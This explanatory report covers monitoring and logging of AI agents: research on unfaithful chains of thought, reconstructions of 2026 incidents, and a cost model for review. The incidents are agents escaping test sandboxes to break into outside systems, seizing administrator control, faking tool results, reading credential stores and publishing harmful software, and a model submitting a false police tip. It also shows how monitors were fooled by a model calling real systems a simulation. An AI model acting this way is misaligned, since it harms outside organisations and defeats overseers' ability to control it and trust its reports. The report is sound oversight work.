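A model writes some of its reasoning after it has in effect settled on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a monitor that read the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer far earlier than the monitor. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning tracked the model's progress more closely. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) also found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the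 reasoning ends, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe that could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's activations to push it toward the opposite decision, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote a justification for the new choice. A log of the reasoning would contain that justification but not the altered activations that led to it.

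Models also fail to mention some of the influences on their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open models that had received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model acknowledged a hint's influence in its reasoning, it did not do so in its final answer, so a company that logs only answers would miss the influence in those cases. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, restricts access to its models' reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's Vertex AI console displays a model's full thinking, but software that calls the model receives only a signed code instead.

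In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, which OpenAI found somewhat reassuring. OpenAI was less optimistic by November. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some training methods can increase this control, and that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI expects both trends to make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

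In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A log of such a solution could contain only the question and the answer, without the steps between them.

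A change in design may be part of the explanation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence. To recompute such a model's activations, an investigator might also need to know how many internal passes it made at each token.

Activations can still provide evidence when a model writes out little of its reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that reason internally, and found that access to activations improved monitoring of both. The monitors also worked on unfamiliar mathematics problems, but not on unfamiliar questions of other kinds. A company that relies on probes therefore needs to retest them whenever its agent takes on a new kind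 of work.

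## What later searches of the logs found in the 2026 incidents

Between January and July 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a murder. Both companies had recorded their agents' work in detail, so they could later search the records and reconstruct most of what happened. The cases show how oversight can fail even when the records are nearly complete. Besides capture, retention and review, the cases also involve a fourth stage, response, which is what staff do after a reviewer or an alarm flags a problem.

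### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. They worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no internet access. But the sandboxes shared Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training had begun to use Artifactory as a message board and to reach the internet. ExploitGym agents later did the same, and on 11 July they began to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes four signs of trouble, three of which appeared before 11 July.

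| Date | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
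| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of Artifactory under heavy use by agents | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving Artifactory accounts | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The clearest failure in responding to an alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The staff who handled the alert correctly identified the test and the message board, but the test continued and the leaders did not learn of the board's importance. The much stronger response on 5 July fixed the flaws that staff had found in Artifactory, but the agents found another flaw and were back on the internet on 8 July.

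The alerts may have made the danger easy to underestimate. A harmless cybersecurity test could also scan a network or overload a server, and neither event shows what an agent is trying to do.

The alarm on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the break-in at Hugging Face. In the hours between the alarm and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI stores passwords and keys. Hugging Face had announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI, a customer, had asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI had taken nine days to learn of its agents' part in the break-in.

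### The monitor that was not running

OpenAI had long used programs to monitor its models' chains of thought, but mainly for coding agents inside the company and less for research workloads such as training and tests. It gives this focus as the only reason for the gap in monitoring. It had also turned off some safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full abilities. That explains why the usual filters did not block the agents, but not the gap in monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the record would not have affected their scores.

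Anthropic had a similar gap. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it monitored its internal coding agents but paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both companies therefore had weaker monitoring for runs where they had asked a model to attack something and removed some of its safeguards.

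OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight and did not give a false alarm rate.

An alert one or two days before the breach would also have come after three signs that staff already had. Its main advantage would have been its content, because the agents' reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of such an alert, and expects them to pause the work if the alert is severe and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. A similar rule might have stopped the test on 27 June.

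### How complete OpenAI's records were

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, gives an outside view of the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chain of thought.

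To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of its computing environment had erased recent steps, and some transcripts ended early. Overall, the investigators believed they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

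The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the times of individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct those times, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. The times matter for working out which agents influenced which, because over a thousand agents were exchanging messages.

OpenAI had first supplied a smaller, more misleading set of about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators saw "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and thought it was a stage of a joint project. On their third visit, when they had the larger set, they learned that it was an agent's name and that a later agent with the same name had coordinated much of the work.

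At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked. METR found only small, obvious tests of such faking, and the steps that set them up remained visible, but it could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI did not observe the same attempts.

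OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the machines that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but they did not have the transcripts from those last days to check.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The model made mistakes that the investigators were slow to catch, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

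### Anthropic's searches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, stopped all such tests on the first day, and had found three incidents by the end of the second. In each one, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model broke into the systems of a real organisation.

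The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Members of Congress noted in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office that it had gone undetected for roughly three months. Two of the three affected organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Anthropic's own transcripts therefore offered the main chance of discovering the incidents.

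The first search also missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. In September, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and that the agent had missed a set with internet access, which included this incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR.

The four incidents involved seven runs in total. A random 1% sample of runs would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance. A reviewer would then have had to recognise the problem.

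Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so live review would have had plenty of time to work. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published harmful software at about its 1,400th. Fifteen real systems then installed it. If the actions were evenly spaced, a monitor would have had at least seven hours to raise an alarm before publication.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that its task had become impossible and tried to abort it. The command failed because of an error in the test software, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Even a simple rule that fired whenever a request to stop failed would have drawn attention to the run, without relying on a language model's judgment.

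After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is good evidence against another large break-in over the internet, but the first scan could have missed harm that never involved an outside address. Finding the four known cases again is also weak evidence that the search could find unfamiliar ones.

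This was difficult partly because neither Anthropic nor its partner had known which test environments were connected to the internet, so they had to infer it later from what the models wrote and received. The example company could avoid this by having a program try to reach an outside address at the start of each run and record the result with the trace.

### Replaying the monitors

Anthropic then ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents to see which would have caught them.

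| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for sandbox escapes | caught | caught | caught |
| Classifiers for cyber misuse | caught | caught | caught |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Offline monitor, with chain of thought | probably missed, about 1% of actions flagged | caught, about 50% of actions flagged during the attack | caught |
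| Offline monitor, without chain of thought | about 50% of actions flagged | not reported | probably missed |

The misuse classifiers did well partly because the task was a simulated attack. They flagged the instructions within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything wrong. They would also flag many harmless runs of these tests, so Anthropic does not use them there. The new live monitor is more promising because Anthropic designed it to catch models that probe their sandbox or unexpectedly reach the internet. But Anthropic built it after the first three incidents, so catching those is weaker evidence that it works than catching new ones would be.

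The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, probably would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim and so concluded that the model's actions were allowed. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result by itself, the copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

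Hiding the chain of thought from the monitor raised the share of Mythos 5's actions it flagged to about half. The same change would probably have made the monitor miss the internal research model's incident, which it caught only when the model wrote about the harm in its reasoning. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate an alarm from either. This would roughly double the computation and produce more false alarms. The replays do not show how many more, because they covered only runs that Anthropic already knew were bad.

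A model's reasoning can mislead people too. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on those statements. METR's investigators had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing.

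Anthropic could correct its first conclusion because it had the full transcripts. It restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the run and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that possibility, but hardly changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Like recomputing activations, this experiment requires the full text the model had received up to the chosen point.

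### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's 9 October report, which says the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

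Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). If that date is right, the tip had gone unnoticed for 72 days. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on a Wednesday (7 October), nine days later. The police then found the submission unread in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

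The police called the delay unacceptable, and most of it passed before the false tip was discovered. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, published earlier in September, had reported no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. A false tip is less severe than a break-in, so the later discovery does not contradict that result, but it shows that a search for the worst incidents can leave others undiscovered. The test was also supposed to use the live web, so internet access alone would not have marked the run as suspicious.

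Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### Which stage failed

The developers may have reviewed too little of their agents' work while it was happening. Another possible explanation is that they had the records they needed but didn't review them or respond to them well enough. These explanations overlap, but the first calls for more live monitoring, while the second also requires better searches and firmer rules about when to stop.

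| Case | Time before the developer found it | What the record held | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | full reasoning and actions, with small gaps | response before the break-in, review during it |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | about 3 months | full transcripts | review |
| Anthropic's January incident | about 7 months | full transcripts | review, including the first search |
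| False police tip | 72 days | the submitted text, in two organisations' records | review |

Retention worked well in all four cases. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it could not have reconstructed the January and April incidents or the police tip. The same would probably be true if it had kept only the transcripts it sampled for review. Capture also worked well, apart from missing times and other small gaps in OpenAI's transcripts. But these searches could not have found an incident that left no record, so the cases are poor evidence of how often capture fails.

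For Anthropic, the facts favour the first reading. Its staff received no alarm before they began to search. They then found three incidents within two days and stopped the tests at once. They responded more slowly to the police tip, but the nine days they took to report it were a small part of the delay. More live review would probably have helped most, if the monitor did not simply accept the model's explanation.

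The second reading fits OpenAI better. Its staff had seen the message board in late May, traced it again in June and found a serious compromise in early July, yet the tests were running when the agents reached Hugging Face. A chain-of-thought monitor would have given staff a clearer warning, which they lacked because review was sparse. But another alert would have prevented the break-in only if someone had stopped the tests, and the staff who handled the June alert had decided that was unnecessary.

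## How to divide a monitoring budget

OpenAI and Anthropic kept nearly complete records and still missed incidents for days or months, so a monitoring budget has to cover reading as well as recording. A company should choose what to capture, keep and review so that this total is as low as possible:

yearly cost = harm before detection + recording and review + false alarms

For each kind of misbehaviour, the expected harm per year before detection is the expected number of incidents per year, times the harm each incident causes per day, times the average detection delay in days.

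Suppose the example company has a check that always finds copied customer records and costs $100 each time. The company expects copying to start twice a year and to do $10,000 of harm for each day it continues. If the company checks every T days, copying continues for T/2 days on average, so the yearly cost is $10,000T for the harm plus $36,500/T for the checks. The total is about $75,000 with weekly checks, $46,500 with daily checks, and about $38,000 with checks every two days, which is close to the best interval.

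The best checking frequency is proportional to the square root of the harm, so a hundredfold difference in harm justifies only a tenfold difference in frequency. If copying did only $100 of harm a day, the company should check every 19 days. A rough estimate of the harm is good enough, because a company that misjudges it by a factor of four will choose an interval that is wrong by a factor of two and pay 25% more than necessary.

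The calculation does not suit an act that does all its damage at once, such as deleting the customer database. Detecting such an act faster prevents little of the damage, so the money is better spent on a block or an approval step.

### When nearly every alert is false

False alarms take up much of the budget because misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 misbehaves, and a monitor flags 95% of bad runs and 1% of harmless ones. In 100 days, the company makes 100,000 runs, of which ten are bad. The monitor flags 9.5 of those on average, along with about 1,000 harmless runs, so about one alert in 106 points to a bad run.

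Better detection barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. Even if a monitor caught every bad run, only one alert in 101 would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make one alert in 12 correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate of bad runs, here one in 10,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, mean that one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every one of those records, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. A rate of one in 1,000 would make about 98% of them false. Axelsson cited studies of power station and paper mill operators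 to argue that staff stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, though nobody had tested this in intrusion detection.

False alarms accumulate over a long run, as they do with a probe's scores. If each run has 100 actions and the errors are independent, a monitor can wrongly flag only one in 10,000 harmless actions to keep false alarms to 1% of harmless runs.

Some monitors do raise alerts that rarely. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 runs, and many of those were deliberate tests by staff. None set off an alert at the highest level. However, a low alert rate does not show how much the monitor missed, and these figures do not cover the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

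### Adding a second monitor

The company can send each alert to a slower, more expensive monitor before it reaches a person. Suppose this second monitor flags 90% of the bad runs it checks and 1% of the harmless ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

| In 100 days | Bad runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9.5 | 1,000 |
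| Flagged by both | 8.6 | 10 |

Nearly half of the remaining alerts are right, and the expensive monitor reads only 1% of the runs. If it worked alone and read every run, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. The combined system does better because a false alarm reaches a person only after two independent mistakes.

Two monitors built on similar models may make the same mistakes. If the second also flagged 20% of the harmless runs flagged by the first, 200 harmless runs would reach staff, and only 4% of the alerts staff received would be correct. The company should therefore measure the second monitor's accuracy on runs that the first has flagged, because its accuracy on ordinary runs may be very different.

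The second monitor cannot catch a bad run that the first one misses, because it reads only the runs the first one flags. In this example, the pair could catch no more than 95% of bad runs even if the second monitor were perfect. The company could make the first monitor more sensitive, so that it flagged 99% of bad runs and 5% of harmless ones. The pair would then catch 8.9 bad runs instead of 8.6, but the second monitor would have to read five times as many runs, and staff would receive 50 false alarms instead of 10.

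If the first stage misses something, staff can search the trace again until the company deletes it, after which the miss is permanent. First-stage misses were also a risk in Anthropic's two-stage search.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs is a poor way to find the misses. Only about one unflagged run in 198,000 is bad, so the company would have to read almost 600,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

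### Skipping observations while nothing looks wrong

The CUSUM chart for slow drift needs a new count every day. Software can count runs without new tests at almost no expense, but a person might have to spend three hours a day judging which of those runs needed tests. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) describes a version of the chart, DE-CUSUM, that skips observations when there is little evidence of a change.

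An ordinary CUSUM resets to zero whenever its sum would go negative. DE-CUSUM lets the sum go negative and then skips observations, adding a fixed amount μ for each one skipped, until the sum is back to zero. Suppose staff now count the runs that lacked tests they needed and keep the same baseline, so the chart adds each day's count minus 105. If the sum is at zero and the count is 95, the sum drops to −10. With μ set to 4, it rises to −6, −2 and then zero, so staff skip three days. A count of 103 would let them skip only one day, so a lower count allows a longer break.

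With these settings, staff would grade on about 40% of days while the agent behaved normally. Once the average rose to 110, the sum would seldom be negative, and they would grade on most days. The company can also limit the breaks by not letting the sum fall below −20, so that staff never skip more than five days in a row.

Banerjee and Veeravalli simulated a shift of three-quarters of a standard deviation. Using half the observations added only a small delay, while using a quarter added about six time steps. DE-CUSUM detected the shift much faster than a CUSUM that skipped half the observations by coin toss. DE-CUSUM's sum is never higher than an ordinary CUSUM's, so with the same limit it never raises a false alarm sooner. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) extends the method to many sensors.

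The proofs assume that observations are independent, that the analyst knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the change lasts. The method would miss a single serious act on a skipped day. It is therefore suitable for rationing review of a complete log, but not for deciding what to log.

### Spacing checks along a run

When a run ends badly, a reviewer may want to know which action caused the failure. Later actions obscure the effects of earlier ones, so the final result is less useful for judging actions near the start of a run than those near the end. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) calculates how far back the final result is useful.

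Suppose each step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between a good and a bad earlier step. After d steps, at most η^d of the difference remains. If Δ² measures the original difference and the reviewer has the results of n runs, the final result can identify a bad step only if it lies within roughly

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. With 1,000 runs, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, this horizon is about 43 actions. In a run of 100 actions, the final results therefore cannot reliably show whether one of the first 57 was at fault. More runs help slowly, as doubling their number extends the horizon by fewer than seven actions.

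An intermediate check, in which a person or program judges the work so far, restarts the count. If every step loses information at the same rate, even spacing is best because it minimizes the longest gap. Two evenly spaced checks in a 100-action run leave gaps of at most 34 actions, which is within the horizon of 43. In a simulated 20-step process with three checks, Emadi found that even spacing gave a worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than random spacing or checks bunched at one end.

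If some steps lose more information than others, it is best to place each check as late as the horizon allows. Suppose η is 0.8 for the first 50 actions, while the agent explores the code, and 0.95 for the rest. With the same 1,000 runs, the checks should come after actions 20, 40 and 96. Three evenly spaced checks would leave gaps of 25 actions in the first half, where the horizon is only 20.

Emadi assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state of the work, and that the full trace is visible and only the judgements of right and wrong are missing. The result therefore concerns where to spend a reviewer's time, and it does not justify logging only every thirtieth action. It also requires many runs with the same fault, so it cannot help with a single theft.

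### Choosing which stages to measure

Many systems divide a task among several agents, such as one that searches the web, one that writes code and one that directs the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, adapt a method from manufacturing to find out which stages of such a system are worth measuring. They represent the condition of the work at stage k by a list of numbers, x_k, and what a monitor can measure by another list, y_k:

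x_k = F x_{k−1} + B u_k + H z_k + noise

y_k = C x_k + noise

Here u_k is the information given to the stage and z_k is any fault that arises there. The matrices F, B, H and C describe how faults and information spread and how much the monitor can measure.

In a simple case, half of any fault at one stage carries over to the next. A fault of size 4 at stage 1 has size 2 at stage 2 and size 1 at stage 3. A fault of size 2 that begins at stage 2 also has size 1 at stage 3, so a monitor that measures only stage 3 can't tell the two apart. Measuring stage 1 as well would distinguish them. AgentSoV looks for measurements that add this kind of information and avoids those that repeat what others show.

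In Magentic-One, where one agent directs several others, AgentSoV located faults as accurately by measuring 10% of the stages as by measuring all of them. It needed much broader coverage on BFCL, a set of tasks in which an agent calls a series of tools. More data sometimes made the results worse. In a third system, for example, hiding the outputs of two agents improved accuracy.

Even with every stage measured, AgentSoV identified the exact faulty step in only about 39% of failed Magentic-One runs, which makes the 10% figure less impressive. GPT-5.5 did worse, with 31.5% at best. AgentSoV's method assumes that faults spread linearly, that noise follows a normal distribution, and that developers have fault-free runs to learn from. It also starts from runs already known to have failed. A company would have to record every stage for a while before it could learn which ones it could skip.

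Two other papers consider how to share a fixed number of checks. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (Di, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that must keep checking outside systems, for example to see whether a delivery has passed inspection. When the budget covered most needs, judging each check by its immediate value preserved almost all of the quality with 42% to 54% fewer checks. When the budget was very tight, saving some checks for later worked better. The example company's second monitor would have the same problem if it read only the first ten alerts each day, since a busy morning would leave no checks for the afternoon.

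*Beyond Martingale Estimators* (Liyanaarachchi, Ulukus and Akar, 2026) divides a total query rate among several sources and lets each source's rate depend on its last reading. The monitor tracked the sources more accurately this way than by querying at a fixed rate. The analysis assumes that the sources do not react to being observed.

### Keeping audits unpredictable

An inspection game does not make that assumption. One player decides what to inspect, and the other, who knows the inspector's habits, decides where to misbehave. Avenhaus analysed nuclear accounting this way.

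Suppose the company can audit either payment work or code changes each day, but not both. Undetected misbehaviour would do $3,000 of harm in payment work and $1,000 in code changes. If the company always audits payments, an opponent who knows this can do $1,000 of harm in code changes every time. If it strictly alternates, the opponent can wait for a day when payments go unaudited and do $3,000 of harm.

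If the company instead chooses at random each day, auditing payments with probability p and code changes otherwise, the expected undetected harm is $3,000(1 − p) if the opponent misbehaves in payments and $1,000p if it misbehaves in code changes. Both equal $750 when p is 0.75, and no other value of p guarantees a lower figure. The company audits payments more often because they are riskier, but code changes still have a 25% chance of being audited each day.

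This result assumes that the opponent knows the probabilities but not each day's choice, that an audit always finds the misbehaviour, and that the company has estimated the harms correctly. Many inspection games also assume that fear of being caught deters people. Someone who gains g by misbehaving undetected and loses L if caught does better by complying when the chance of an audit exceeds g/(g + L). It is unclear what would count as such a loss for an AI agent, so the company should rely on audits to find misbehaviour, not to deter it.

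Most agent errors involve no opponent, and random audits find these errors about as well as regularly spaced audits do. But making checks unpredictable can require more of them. In the run of 100 actions, two evenly spaced checks were enough. The company could instead place one check at random within each of the first four blocks of 22 actions, which would keep every gap to at most 43 actions but take four checks.

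### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement covers only events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the organisations that supply these systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers) to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

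These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's sections on high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

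The example company's agent fixes software faults, so it probably falls outside the high-risk rules. It would fall within them if the company used it to rank job applicants.

No settled standard defines what an agent's log should contain. One proposal, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), is a draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has no formal standing there, and its first version was due to expire on 29 September 2026. It is also an unreliable guide to the law, since it wrongly places the six-month rule in Article 12.

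The draft is still useful as a design. Every entry records the agent, its version, the action and the outcome, and includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry. Refused actions have their own outcome code. Each session should end with an entry that records the total number of entries, which helps reveal missing ones. Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others.

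### Privacy

Unlike the retention rules, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data an organisation can keep. An organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, keep it only as long as that purpose requires, and must often delete a person's data on request. A complete trace of the example company's agent would contain the payment details of every customer the agent looked up. The log could then become a better target for a thief than the database, especially if more staff can read it.

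Sharif's draft keeps raw content out of the audit log and stores only hashes of the inputs, outputs and reasoning. An investigator who already has a copy of what the agent received can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. Without a copy, the investigator can't tell from the hash whose details the agent read at 10:14. Hashing doesn't guarantee privacy either, because anyone who can list the possible values, such as all six-digit customer numbers, can hash each one and look for a match. The draft therefore treats some hashes as personal data. Organisations that need the raw content may keep it in a separate system with its own access controls.

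To handle deletion requests, the draft replaces an entry with a "tombstone", which records when and why someone deleted the content and keeps the original hash so that the chain can still be checked. Anyone with permission to create tombstones could use one to hide evidence, so the company should require a second person to approve each one.

The company can meet both sets of duties by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. Counts and times contain little personal data, so the company can keep them for years. It can encrypt the content of traces, store it for a fixed period, and log every time someone opens it. Passwords and full card numbers are no use in most investigations, so the logger can remove them at capture and leave a note of what it removed.

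### Record everything, or less?

People who favour recording and keeping everything argue that nobody can predict what an investigator will need. The 2026 incidents support them, because Anthropic could investigate a seven-month-old break-in only because it had kept transcripts. The main objections are that keeping everything can harm privacy and create a false sense of security, since the transcripts did not help Anthropic notice the break-in sooner.

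Others would record everything but review selectively, because reading traces costs far more than storing them. If storage costs 3 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping 200 days of the example company's traces, or 80 gigabytes, would cost about 8 cents a day. Having even a cheap language model read the new traces might cost $20 a day. A company a thousand times larger would pay $80 a day for storage and $20,000 a day for reading. But with selective review, misbehaviour can sit unread in the log until someone thinks to look for it.

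Thinning at capture is easiest to justify when the records are very large, as with activations, when recording slows the service, as Google found with Dapper, or when the content is very sensitive. A service that handles medical or legal conversations may decide never to log some content, so that it can't be stolen from the logs. But then the operator may never learn what happened in some incidents.

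The choice therefore depends on the type of data. At the example company, it is best to record all of an agent's text and actions and review them selectively. It makes sense to record fewer activations, which the company may be able to recompute, and to leave out secrets such as passwords. If the agent's work involved customers' medical histories, the company would have good reason to leave out much more.

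### A scheme for the example company

The scheme combines complete counts, heartbeats, full traces in a long buffer, snapshots, triggers and random review. The costs assume 20 cents per million tokens for a small language model, $5 per million for a large one, and $60 an hour for staff.

| Part | Amount | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for every run and a short entry for every action | 21 MB a day | under 1 cent |
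| Heartbeat every minute and a test of the triggers every hour | under 1 MB a day | under 1 cent |
| Full traces, kept for 200 days | 80 GB in total | 8 cents |
| Daily snapshots of 10 GB, kept for 200 days | 2,000 GB in total | $2 |
| Small model reads every run | 100 million tokens a day | $20 |
| Large model reads flagged runs and 20 random ones | 3 million tokens a day | $15 |
| Staff investigate alerts | one every five days, 3 hours each | $33 |
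| Staff read two random runs in full | 10 hours a week | $86 |
| Planted test cases | 4 hours a week | $34 |

The total is about $190 a day, or $70,000 a year. Staff time accounts for 80% of it and storage for about 1%, so keeping fewer log entries would save almost nothing.

An ordinary program uses the client's records to count, for each run, the customer records read, files opened, tests run, requests refused and data sent to each outside address. The company totals these counts by agent, account and destination, and applies a daily limit and a CUSUM to the totals. It keeps the counts for years because they take only about 1 megabyte a day.

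The triggers determine which runs get urgent attention, but not what the company records. They fire on deletions, refused requests for sensitive data, failed attempts to stop a run, and any change to the access check or the logger's settings. For deletions of live data, the software also waits for a person's approval. When a trigger fires, the company keeps the whole run for longer than the usual 200 days, along with other runs that involved the same files, accounts or customers. Between snapshots, the database's log records every change, and its entries are numbered so that missing ones can be detected.

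The random reviews give a minimum level of attention to runs that nothing has flagged. The software chooses them after the runs have finished, so neither the agent nor the staff can know the selection in advance. The large model reads 7,300 random runs a year. If it detects 90% of bad runs and finds none in a year's sample, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 2,200 is bad. A sample this size can reveal a fairly common kind of misbehaviour that no rule covers, but it is too small to find the rarest kinds.

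The table shows how the scheme would deal with the six kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | What should catch it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the live database | Approval step | none, because the deletion waits |
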